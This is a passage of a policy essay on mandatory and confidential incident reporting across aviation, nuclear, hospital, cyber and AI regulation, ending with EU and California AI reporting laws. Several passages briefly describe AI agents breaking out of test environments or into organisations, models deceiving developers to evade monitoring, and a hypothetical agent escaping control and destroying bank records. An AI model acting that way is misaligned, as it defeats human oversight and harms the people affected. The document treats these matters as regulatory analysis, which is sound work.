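In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), James Q. Wilson analyzes rules by who bears the costs and who benefits. The costs of reporting fall on companies and professionals who know exactly what they will have to do, while the benefits are spread among people who seldom lobby for the rules because they will never learn which report saved them. Wilson thought such rules could still pass when a politician or campaigner used a scandal to rouse the public. When there is no scandal, regulators hear mostly from the people who must report. For instance, when the NRC loosened its event-reporting rules in 2000, commenters raised seven specific objections to its list of safety systems, and the agency changed the list or its wording in response to six of them.

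Companies and professionals also fear that lawyers will use their reports in court, so legislators have often given them legal protection. In 1934 Congress barred litigants from using air-crash findings, and in 1986 it limited lawsuits over vaccines. When it required hospitals to report device failures in 1990, it generally kept those reports out of private lawsuits. The EU's 2014 aviation rules restrict punishment instead. If such interests shape the rules, new reporting duties should usually come with protections like these, and opponents who are strong enough should get the protection without the duty, as American hospitals did in 2005.

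The best evidence for this explanation comes from two rules that apply to the same hospitals. A hospital must report a death that a medical device may have caused, but not one caused by giving a patient the wrong tablets, although it has equal reason to fear a lawsuit in both cases.

One important difference is that devices already had a national regulator. Manufacturers had been reporting to the FDA since 1984, and the agency could keep a product off the market, so Congress only had to add hospitals to an existing system. No federal agency supervises treatment the way the FDA supervises devices. States license hospitals and doctors, and a private body accredits most hospitals. A national duty to report errors would have required a new regulator or new powers for an existing one, against the opposition of doctors and hospitals in every state. Congress could have overcome this obstacle, since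 Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, pays nearly every hospital and already attaches conditions to the money.

### Thirteen rule changes

The table below covers changes in the three sectors. Hazard counts as rising if use or estimated harm grew over roughly the previous decade. A disaster counts as recent if it came within about four years of the change and was clearly connected to it. Some of these judgements are debatable.

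| Year and change | Direction | Had hazard risen? | Recent disaster? | Who pushed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1934: US must publish causes of serious air crashes | Tighter | Yes, more passengers | Yes, the Rockne crash | Congress |
| 1962: US drug companies must report reactions | Tighter | Yes, wider use | Yes, thalidomide | Senator Kefauver, FDA staff |
| 1974: US nuclear firms and suppliers must report defects | Tighter | Yes, more and larger reactors | No | Congress |
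| 1980: US reactors must phone within an hour | Tighter | Yes, more and larger reactors | Yes, Three Mile Island | NRC |
| 1984: US device makers must report | Tighter | Yes, wider use | No | House investigators, FDA |
| 1986: US vaccinators must report listed reactions | Tighter | No | No | Vaccine makers, parents |
| 1990: US hospitals must report device failures | Tighter | Yes, wider use | Arguably, broken heart valves | House investigators |
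| 1997: US device distributors no longer report | Looser | Yes, wider use | No | Device industry, Congress |
| 2000: US reactors get longer deadlines | Looser | No | No | Utilities, NRC |
| 2005: US hospital error reporting stays voluntary | No duty | Yes, a high estimate of deaths | No | Doctors, hospitals |
| 2014: EU widens near-miss reporting | Tighter | Yes, more traffic | No | European Commission |
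| 2019: NIH drops gene therapy reports | Looser | More use, but less feared | No | Heads of NIH and FDA |
| 2020: US aircraft makers must disclose critical systems | Tighter | Yes, more automation | Yes, the 737 MAX crashes | Congress, victims' families |

Hazard had risen before eight of the nine tightenings, but it had also risen before Congress released device distributors from mandatory reporting in 1997 and before it declined in 2005 to make hospitals report errors. Use of nearly all these technologies grew in nearly every decade, so hazard had almost always risen. Rising hazard therefore can't explain why a rule changed in one year and not in the ten years before.

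Disasters explain the timing of the changes better than growing hazard does. Four of the nine tightenings clearly followed a disaster, and none of the loosenings did. A fifth tightening arguably did too, because Congress extended medical device reporting in 1990 amid a scandal over an artificial heart valve that had broken inside several hundred patients, most of whom died.

The other four tightenings need a different explanation. Congress passed the 1974 law while it was breaking up the old nuclear agency. In 1986, vaccine makers wanted relief from lawsuits, and the European Commission was replacing an existing directive. The 1984 device rule is harder to classify, because the Dalkon Shield injuries had started the process long before, but a House investigation in 1983 helped to finish it. Counting the rule as a delayed response to a disaster would let the disaster explanation account for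 one more case, but would make its prediction about timing much vaguer.

The interests explanation accounts best for the cases where reporting rules were loosened. In 1997 and 2000, the industries subject to the rules wanted them relaxed and faced little organised opposition. The explanation fits gene therapy less well, because the agencies themselves wanted to drop the NIH reports.

Thirteen cases are too few to settle the question, and they are not a fair sample. They all come from sectors that ended up with extensive reporting rules, so they exclude technologies that grew dangerous but never acquired such rules. The table also leaves out disasters after which reporting rules barely changed. The Tenerife collision of 1977 led mainly to changes in radio phrases and crew training. The painkiller Vioxx, which Merck withdrew in 2004, probably caused tens of thousands of heart attacks in the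 United States. Congress responded in 2007 with new powers for the FDA to order safety studies and a system for searching health records, but it did not change the 15-day rule for drug companies.

Hindsight also makes it easy to link a rule change to a disaster. A serious air crash happens in most four-year periods, so almost any change to an aviation rule will come shortly after one. Requiring evidence of a clear connection helps, but that evidence often comes from lawmakers, who have every reason to mention a famous disaster when defending a bill. A better test would choose technologies without looking at their rules, then check every year, including years without rule changes, to see whether rules changed more often after disasters.

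### Cyberattacks as an outside check

US cyberattack reporting is a case from outside the three sectors. A 2012 bill to set up voluntary reporting failed after the US Chamber of Commerce opposed it, and Congress passed a voluntary system in December 2015, according to Roll Call's *Congress seeks to compel infrastructure operators to report cyberattacks* (2021). Dependence on computers was growing all this time. There were also two large attacks, but neither led to a general duty to report. In 2015 the government disclosed that hackers had stolen records on more than 21 million people from its personnel office, and in 2017 the NotPetya malware did about $10 billion of damage worldwide.

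Two later attacks had more effect. In December 2020 the security company FireEye announced that hackers had broken into its systems. This led to the discovery that Russian spies had used software from another firm, SolarWinds, to reach at least ten federal agencies and several hundred companies. FireEye had no duty to tell the government. In May 2021 criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline, which supplies petrol to the East Coast, and the shutdown caused days of shortages. Colonial told the FBI and assumed the news would reach the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps protect such companies. Roll Call reports that CISA's officials complained of waiting days for details.

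The Transportation Security Administration already had the power to regulate pipelines and used it within three weeks. Its directive required cyber incident reports within 12 hours. *Cyber Proposals Should Reject Impractical Obligations and Victim Shaming*, a law firm's article on the industry's side, complained about this requirement at the time. A year later the agency relaxed the deadline to 24 hours.

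Congress took longer. At a hearing in September 2021, trade groups for gas, telecoms, banking and technology companies supported a mandatory system. They asked for confidentiality, protection from lawsuits and at least 72 hours to report, while one Senate proposal would have allowed only 24. The legislation was then left out of the annual defence bill because lawmakers could not agree whom its ransomware rules should cover, according to CyberScoop's *Proposal for industries to report big cyberattacks, ransomware payments wins Senate approval*.

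The Senate passed it in March 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Senate Passes Peters and Portman Landmark Legislative Package* called it urgent because Russia might launch cyberattacks in retaliation for American support of Ukraine. So the final push came partly from lawmakers' fear of a future disaster. Birkland's definition of a focusing event does not cover a feared disaster, but Kingdon's idea of a policy window does.

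President Biden signed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act on 15 March 2022. It gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. In return, regulators may not base enforcement on what a company reports, and the public cannot obtain the reports under freedom of information law (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*).

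These duties depend on a detailed rule from CISA, which has still not taken effect. The agency published a proposal in April 2024 that it estimated would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). The law required a final version by October 2025. That date slipped to May 2026 after the proposal annoyed industry, according to The Record's *CISA official says CIRCIA cyber reporting update is 'weeks' away*, and later to September. CISA sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026 for a review that can take 90 days, and it was still there on 11 November, according to federal records cited in MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026).

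Companies have used the delay to argue for a narrower rule. The proposal covers every organisation in 16 sectors that is too big to count as a small business, and some smaller ones. At public meetings in June 2026, many speakers asked CISA to drop the size test, and several warned that the agency would be overwhelmed by trivial reports. CISA had said in its *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024) that it was more worried about getting too few reports than too many. It argued that analysts need reports of many incidents to tell a coordinated campaign from an isolated attack, and that technology could help them manage the volume. By 2026 it was asking critics to suggest exact wording. Fein and colleagues nevertheless expect the requirements to change little.

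Growing hazard alone had produced only a voluntary system by 2015. The SolarWinds and Colonial attacks did much to produce a mandatory one, but earlier disasters had not, so something else must have changed. One possible factor is CISA, which Congress created only in 2018. Another is that important trade groups had come to accept a duty to report on terms they found acceptable. The history of medical devices is similar, including the slow arrival of a rule after a fast-moving scandal. This is still only one case, and an unusual one, because a hacked company is the victim of a crime and the government wants its report partly to catch the criminal.

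### Hazard as the limit, disaster as the trigger

The explanations can be combined. Hazard might limit how strict reporting rules can become, while disasters determine when the rules tighten towards that limit. This would explain why airlines must report incidents sooner than drone pilots, and why airline rules can stay the same for years while traffic grows.

This view is weak because nobody can observe the limit. If rules stay loose after a disaster, a defender can always say that the hazard was too small to support stricter ones. To avoid this, somebody would have to measure the hazard before looking at the rules, and the result would depend on the measure. If hazard means total deaths, the view fails. Even by the lower 1999 estimate, errors in American hospitals killed far more people each year than crashes of American airliners, yet airlines face much stricter federal reporting.

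The worst single event is a better measure, but harm from a common cause probably fits best. The worst single event separates reactors and airliners, which can kill many people at once, from hospital errors, which usually kill one. It doesn't explain why drug companies have strict duties, since a dose of medicine also harms one patient at a time. Harm from a common cause does, because one badly designed drug or aircraft can hurt hundreds of people before anyone notices, while hospital errors have thousands of separate causes. This common-cause measure was chosen to fit the cases, so it needs testing on others.

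The combined view would be much less plausible if an industry's reporting deadlines and thresholds kept tightening for a decade or more without any disaster or scandal. The EU's 2014 aviation regulation comes fairly close, but it is a single step. The view would also be much less plausible if a technology with little potential for common-cause harm acquired rules as strict as those for reactors and kept them for many years.

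Airlines in Europe and the United States fly the same models of aircraft and study the same crashes, yet European law requires pilots to report many near misses that American pilots may choose not to report. Such differences also weaken the view that growing hazard or particular disasters tightened the rules, because they suggest that politics explains much of how strict the rules are.

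## Compulsory or confidential reporting

People who design reporting systems disagree about whether a regulator learns more by legally requiring reports, as in European aviation, or by promising to protect people who report, as in NASA's system. Proposals for AI incident reporting now differ on the same question.

Supporters of a legal duty to report argue that a company with something to hide won't volunteer it, and that the public needs to know whom to hold responsible. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that medical device manufacturers, which are required to report, send 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database. They also cite a study that found consumer complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% on average under state laws requiring companies to report cyber incidents to the attorney general. The laws may have deterred firms from unsafe practices.

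Supporters of confidentiality reply that often only the person who made a mistake knows about it. A pilot who misread a chart can explain what misled her, and no inspector can reconstruct that from radar data. The law can require her to report the mistake, but if she landed safely and says nothing, probably nobody will find out.

### Why learning and accountability conflict

The World Health Organization described two kinds of system in its draft guidelines on adverse event reporting (2005). Systems meant for accountability are usually mandatory and limited to a list of serious events, such as an unexpected death or surgery on the wrong body part. Systems meant for learning are usually voluntary and accept a much wider range of events. The WHO advised that a learning system should be confidential, not punish reporters, and be independent of anyone who could punish them.

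A surgeon deciding whether to report a mistake illustrates the conflict. Suppose that reporting costs her $10,000 on average in legal trouble and lost reputation. If she stays silent and somebody finds out, she pays the same $10,000 plus a fine for hiding it. When a patient has died on the operating table, the chance of discovery might be 90%, and a fine of about $1,100 would make reporting cheaper. When she nearly cut the wrong artery and nobody noticed, the chance might be 2%, and the fine would have to be about $490,000.

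Penalties work better for visible disasters than for near misses. No legislature will fine a surgeon half a million dollars for not reporting a near miss, but it can more easily make reporting safer by promising that nobody will use the report against her. The figures are invented, and the example leaves out that many people report because they think it is right.

Wei and Heim therefore suggest that a government with both aims may need separate systems. They add that a regulator may avoid asking for reports that would make it look bad. According to research they cite, even anonymity doesn't entirely remove the fear of reprisal.

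A law can require a report and also forbid anyone to punish the reporter because of it, as the EU's aviation rules do. The choice between "mandatory" and "confidential" reporting is therefore partly a false one. Evidence from hospitals helps to show what compulsion and protection each contribute.

### What American hospitals miss

Under-reporting is hard to measure because there is usually no list of the events that went unreported. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) compiled one by having reviewers search the medical records of a national sample of Medicare patients for cases in which care had harmed the patient. The office then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had recorded these cases.

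HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) found that all 189 hospitals it examined had an incident reporting system, but that these systems captured an estimated 14% of patient harm. Staff reported 40 of the harm events it examined, of which 28 led to investigations and five to policy changes.

| | Patients discharged in October 2008 | Patients discharged in October 2018 |
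|---|---|---|
| Harm events in the sample | 293 | 299, with hospital replies on 266 |
| What counted as capturing an event | A report in the incident reporting system | A record in that system or any other surveillance system |
| Captured | 14% | 35% |
| Missed | 86% | 49%, with another 16% unclear |

In the first study, administrators said that about 61% of all the events went unreported because staff did not see them as reportable. Another 25% were of a kind that staff commonly reported but had not reported that time. Fear is not among these explanations, although a nurse who kept quiet to protect a colleague would be unlikely to have told the administrators. If the explanations are broadly right, they are a problem for both sides of the dispute, because neither a fine nor a promise of immunity will get staff to report something they do not recognise as an incident.

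The follow-up, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, again attributed missed events to narrow definitions of harm. The two studies counted different things, so the fall in missed events from 86% to 49% is not a reliable measure of improvement. In the second study, hospitals found most of the events they captured by reviewing medical records or monitoring patients in real time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. They may have become better at searching for harm without staff becoming more willing to report it. Hospitals were also no more likely to capture severe harm than temporary harm.

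In a companion memo, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, Maxwell (2025) found that hospitals were legally required to report 15 of the 94 captured events to the federal Medicare agency or their state, but reported five. They reported one of the eight events that states required them to report. The unreported events included two that contributed to patients' deaths, one of them after a five-day delay in surgery for dying intestinal tissue.

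Hospitals had already recorded these events internally, so they could not claim to be unaware of them. Maxwell thinks confusion over the rules probably contributed to the failure to report. One hospital did not report an infection because staff believed the patient had arrived with it, although it had developed more than three days after admission.

Voluntary reporting did worse, with hospitals sending outside bodies only seven of the 79 captured events they did not have to report. The figure excludes reports to the private safety organisations that Congress set up in 2005, because the law keeps them secret even from the inspector general. But the inspector general's office found that this confidential scheme had not led to learning on a national scale. According to HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program*, some hospitals were reluctant to share data for national use because they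 were unsure the legal protection would hold.

The samples are small, and the memo counted "don't know" as a failure to report. Still, they show that a duty to report does not by itself produce complete data, even for deaths. Hospitals complied slightly more often with the Medicare agency's rules, reporting four of nine infections. The agency can cut payments by 1% to hospitals that do not routinely report, but with so few cases the difference in compliance could be chance.

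### Denmark requires reports and protects reporters

Danish air traffic control offers a rare comparison of reporting before and after a change in the law. In 2000 the head of the controllers' association said on national television that fear of punishment kept controllers from reporting many cases of aircraft flying too close together. The following year parliament changed the law so that controllers and pilots risked a penalty for failing to report, but received immunity if they reported promptly, unless they had committed sabotage or been under the influence of drink or drugs. The law also required the authority receiving the reports to keep them confidential.

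Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, received 980 reports in the first year of the new system, compared with 15 the year before, according to Naviair's Peter Majgård Nørbjerg. Reports of aircraft coming too close rose from about 15 to between 40 and 50, so most of the new reports concerned other problems. The law introduced penalties for not reporting and immunity for reporting at the same time, so it is unclear from the figures which of them changed people's behaviour.

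Denmark extended the idea to hospitals in 2004. Health workers must report adverse events, including near misses, and neither their employer nor the authorities may discipline them because of a report. Local staff analyse the reports, and a national body receives them without names and circulates the lessons. Patients can claim compensation without proving negligence, and those who want to hold somebody responsible use a separate complaints system.

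Danish hospitals filed several thousand reports in the first year. A decade later the total was well over 100,000 a year, though by then the duty also covered care outside hospitals, and patients and relatives could report too. So compulsory reporting need not frighten people into silence. But the totals don't show what share of harm goes unreported, which the American record reviews measured, or whether reporting has made Danish patients safer.

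### Under-reporting in aviation

Aviation reporting also has gaps. From 2001 to 2004 NASA surveyed about 24,000 airline and private pilots by telephone. The Associated Press revealed in 2007 that the survey had found at least twice as many bird strikes, near collisions and runway incursions as other government monitoring systems. The comparison was rough because the survey could count an event twice if two pilots described it. NASA had at first refused to release the results, saying that they might damage public confidence and the airlines' profits, even though people trust it with reports because it has no stake in the airlines.

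Reporting of bird strikes later became much more complete. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA, although reporting is voluntary. More than ten systems contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%.

After geese disabled both engines of an airliner that then landed in the Hudson River in 2009, the FAA proposed keeping the bird-strike database from the public. It argued that airports and airlines would otherwise stop reporting strikes. The transportation secretary overruled it, and the number of reports kept rising, probably helped by the publicity after the Hudson landing. But nobody gets into trouble for hitting a bird, and confidentiality may matter much less when a report carries no blame.

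### Did NASA's system save lives?

People who want a confidential system for AI often claim that NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System greatly reduced deaths. Convergence Analysis, a research group, wrote in its 2024 review of AI regulation that the system was known for "drastically reducing the fatality rate in US aviation during its launch", but gave no figures.

The dates do not fit well. The system opened in April 1976, but in May 1979 an American Airlines DC-10 lost an engine on take-off from Chicago and crashed, killing 273 people, still the highest death toll of any air accident on American soil. In 1985 accidents involving US airlines killed roughly 500 people. The fatal accident rate did fall over the long run, but it had already dropped steeply in the 1960s as jets replaced less reliable piston-engined airliners.

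Other measures arrived at almost the same time as NASA's system. After the crash near Dulles in 1974, the FAA ordered large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. US airliners then crashed into hillsides much less often. Around 1980, airlines began teaching junior officers to challenge captains. After two aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986, Congress required airliners to have automatic collision warnings, and airlines had fitted them by the end of 1993. Weather radar and flight simulators also improved.

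Nobody has separated the effect of the reports from these other causes, and it might be impossible to do so, since a report can itself lead to better equipment or training. Comparing countries doesn't settle this either, because accident rates fell broadly across rich countries, including those that set up similar systems years later. A more defensible claim is that the reports revealed specific hazards that regulators would otherwise have missed. Wei and Heim cite evidence that the system produced information unavailable elsewhere.

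The system has also been hard to copy. American railways got a similar confidential programme, run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective.

### The warnings near Washington

US airlines went almost 16 years without a major fatal crash. Then, on 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board.

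The NTSB soon found that there had been plenty of warning. Between October 2021 and December 2024, the airport handled 944,179 commercial flights. In 15,214 cases, an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these, or about two a month, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. Records going back to 2011, some of them from voluntary reporting programmes, showed that a helicopter had triggered an airliner's collision warning at least once a month.

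One of the helicopter routes passed beneath the approach to a runway, where a helicopter at the highest permitted altitude could be as little as 75 feet below a landing aircraft. The FAA had data that would have shown how often aircraft came close, and it had kept the route open.

In its final findings in January 2026, the NTSB blamed the FAA for putting the route so close to the approach, for not regularly reviewing the routes and the available data, and for not acting on recommendations to reduce the risk. It also faulted the air traffic system for relying on pilots to see and avoid each other, and the helicopter crew for not keeping clear of the jet.

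A stricter duty to report would probably have made little difference here. Radar and satellite tracking had recorded the encounters whether or not pilots or airlines reported them, and pilots had also filed confidential reports. As at Davis-Besse, the agency that could have removed the hazard had not done the necessary analysis. Designers of a new system should probably worry at least as much about the duties of the body that receives reports as about those of the people who send them.

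### What the AI proposals would require

In their paper for CSET, Dixon and Frase propose a hybrid system that combines mandatory reports of certain incidents with voluntary and citizen reporting. A single federal authority would set minimum requirements, which other agencies and organisations could adapt. An independent board would investigate the causes of significant incidents and recommend changes, much as the NTSB does for transport.

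The paper left the contents of the mandatory list for later work, and this is where the dispute has since become sharpest. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that Zaheed Kara published in September 2026, wants near misses on the list. GovAI, a research organisation, wrote it after a summer in which outsiders learned of several break-ins by AI agents largely because companies or researchers chose to disclose them. The brief makes seven recommendations:

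- extend mandatory reporting to near misses
- cover incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
- make it easier to trace an action to the agent responsible
- specify which data developers must preserve
- pilot safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports
- make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry

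Three of these address the surgeon's problem directly. If developers must keep their logs and investigators can trace an agent's actions, a company is less likely to get away with hiding a near miss. The safe harbour makes reporting one less risky. The last recommendation comes closest to addressing the failure at Washington, although it puts most of the work on developers, and a regulator could still ignore what they send.

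The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for developers of advanced AI, takes nearly the opposite position, arguing that voluntary channels generally suit near misses better and that "overly broad mandatory reporting triggers" could discourage companies from sharing early warnings. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a similar split, with mandatory reports for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving biological or nuclear materials, and voluntary reports for near misses.

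The forum's concern about volume is reasonable. The FDA left tens of thousands of reports of device malfunctions unread in the 1990s, and an AI regulator could receive too many trivial reports to review. But this is mainly a reason to define near misses carefully. Voluntary reporting of near misses works only if companies take part, and AI developers compete more fiercely than airlines do over safety-relevant information. Wei and Heim add that some of the FAA's voluntary programmes depend on trade unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. On the evidence so far, a narrow duty to report, with strong protection for those who do, as in Danish aviation, looks more promising than either side's preferred channel alone.

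### SAFE

On 4 August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft for a voluntary scheme, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat among the contributors. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data* reports that the alliance had grown to more than 120 organisations, and links the proposal to tests in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked real organisations.

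Under SAFE, companies would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence. SAFE would notify organisations at risk, look for safeguards that kept failing, and publish guidance and reusable tests where appropriate. The draft calls for independent governance so that no company or part of the industry controls the findings. In August, SAFE was only a request for comments, with no operator or body ready to receive reports.

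The proposal cites NASA's system as a model, but NASA is a public agency with nothing to sell. SAFE has no equivalent agency, as Gabriel Accascina, a pilot who once reported his own airspace mistake to NASA, points out in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* Governments would be "non-controlling observers" of a system built around the participating organisations. Accascina wants reports to stay confidential and their lessons to be public by default. A company could correct errors in a finding or warn that publishing it would be dangerous, but would not have the final say.

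Another difference is harder to fix. NASA's system attracts reports partly because filing one can save a pilot from a suspension. A reader who raised this beneath the article doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies similar immunity so soon after their agents had broken out of test environments. He added that controllers can often see a pilot's mistake on radar, while outsiders may know nothing about an AI incident until the company discloses it. SAFE can't offer immunity from regulators or give investigators access to a company's logs. Accascina conceded this but replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none existed.

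### Lawsuits

Companies may fear private lawsuits more than regulators. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, gives the fear of lawsuits as the main reason companies have not contributed to a shared pool of incidents in the eight years since he began work on the AI Incident Database. A good incident report describes the harm and explains its cause, and an injured person's lawyer has to prove both. A company that writes frank reports about its AI could end up handing them to a court. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits waiting.

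McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the firm's liability. This might fix the product, but it doesn't help other developers and leaves victims less likely to learn what happened. He advises governments to start with security incidents, because agencies already collect data on software vulnerabilities and companies find this less threatening. That could be practical, but it would leave out cases such as a chatbot that encourages a teenager to harm himself.

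The usual reply is to protect the report. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends shielding developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that they could pay a deposit when they join a voluntary framework and get it back in stages if they participate in good faith. There is some evidence that legal protection encourages reporting. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports, although survey answers are weaker evidence than actual behaviour.

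A law can protect an incident report without excusing the incident. In 1934 Congress barred the use of crash investigators' findings in lawsuits, but families could still sue the airline using other evidence. An AI law could similarly keep a developer's incident report out of court while requiring the developer to preserve the underlying logs, which an injured person could still demand. Companies would object that the logs are often the most damaging evidence. But without them, a person harmed by an AI system might be unable to prove the case, because the evidence, unlike the wreckage of an aircraft, would be entirely on the company's servers.

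## What AI developers must report today

As of December 2026, the most important laws requiring AI developers to report incidents are in the European Union, three American states and China. Most of these duties apply only after someone has been harmed, and several have not yet taken effect. The United States has no general federal reporting requirement, and the one federal order that covered a common use of AI became looser in 2025.

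### High-risk systems in Europe

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes two reporting duties. The first, in Article 73, applies to companies that provide "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. They must report every "serious incident" to the authorities of the country where it happened. The definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

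A company must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or probably did. It has at most two days after learning of a disruption to infrastructure, ten after learning of a death, and 15 after learning of any other incident. It must also investigate, but until it has told the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could hide the cause, much as American airlines must preserve wreckage.

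Article 73 is unusually broad because it covers violations of rights. If recruitment software rejects applicants because they are women, the supplier may still have to report it within 15 days, even though nobody is physically hurt. But rejected applicants seldom know why they were rejected, so the supplier may never hear of the problem. If testers catch the fault before anyone uses the software, the supplier does not have to report it, because the definition leaves out near misses.

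None of this has much practical effect yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect and postponed them. The National Law Review reported that month that the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but those rules determine which systems count as high-risk, so it probably has nothing to apply to until then. None of the six measures of strictness captures this postponement, although it means 16 more months without reports.

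### The largest general-purpose models

The Act's second duty, in Article 55, has applied since August 2025. It requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", but sets no number of days. These models can do many kinds of task and are powerful enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations).

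A Code of Practice published in 2025 fills that gap. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, lists its deadlines:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights (the numbers that a model learns in training and that anyone needs to run a copy)
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment

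The Code's five-day item has no equivalent in Article 73. It lowers the reporting threshold because it covers the theft of a model's weights, which may hurt nobody. The Code also asks for more information than most AI laws do. While an incident is unresolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must give the root cause, the chain of events and the corrections, much like the written reports that American reactor operators send to the NRC.

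Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed it, while Meta refused and must show that it complies with Article 55 by other adequate means. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### California's four kinds of incident

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, was the first American law to make developers of the most advanced models report incidents. It applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. The company must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable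 authority.

The text of the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a "catastrophic risk" materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception

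A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

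These thresholds are high. Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, escapes its operator's control and destroys a bank's records, causing $900 million in damage. The third kind does not apply because nobody is physically injured, and the second probably doesn't because the damage is below $1 billion. Unless the agent also deceived its developer, the developer probably wouldn't have to report the incident. In Pennsylvania, by contrast, a nurse who gives a patient the wrong tablet has to report it, even after catching the mistake in time to prevent harm.

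The report can be very short. It must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model. It does not have to explain the cause or describe a remedy. The company may amend the report later if it learns more.

When a "large" developer fails to report, the state's Attorney General, and no one else, can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer is large if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Smaller developers that train a model above the threshold must also report incidents, but they do not risk this fine if they hide one.

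### Putting California's law into effect

SB 53 follows an approach known as "trust but verify". Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describe it as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while the government checks their claims. They argue that regulators who act early may entrench bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Incident reports are supposed to ease this dilemma by supplying evidence.

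For incidents, the Act relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying what they report. The emergency office must review companies' reports, but the Act does not give it the power to demand their logs or inspect their computers. Members of the public can also report incidents, which might expose a company that kept quiet, but the office does not have to read those reports. Ziosi and colleagues name two tasks for the state: deciding how to sort incoming information about incidents, and making sure it receives enough about the serious ones. The FDA struggled with sorting and left thousands of device reports unread. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the report with Ziosi, has since joined the emergency office.

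The public will learn little about individual cases, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from requests under the state's public records law. The office must publish an anonymized summary each year, but only from January 2027, so the law's first year has passed without any official account of how many incidents companies reported. The Act also offers no safe harbour, since it neither promises leniency to companies that report nor bars injured people from using a report in court.

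California's Department of Technology must advise each year on whether to change the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but this review doesn't cover the definition of "critical safety incident". Governor Gavin Newsom asked experts in an executive order of 18 September 2026 whether to extend that definition to more cases in which developers lose control of a model (Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026)). The experts' proposals, published two months later, include broader incident reporting and a state power to order an emergency shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The legislature would have to act before developers had any new duty to report.

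### New York and Illinois

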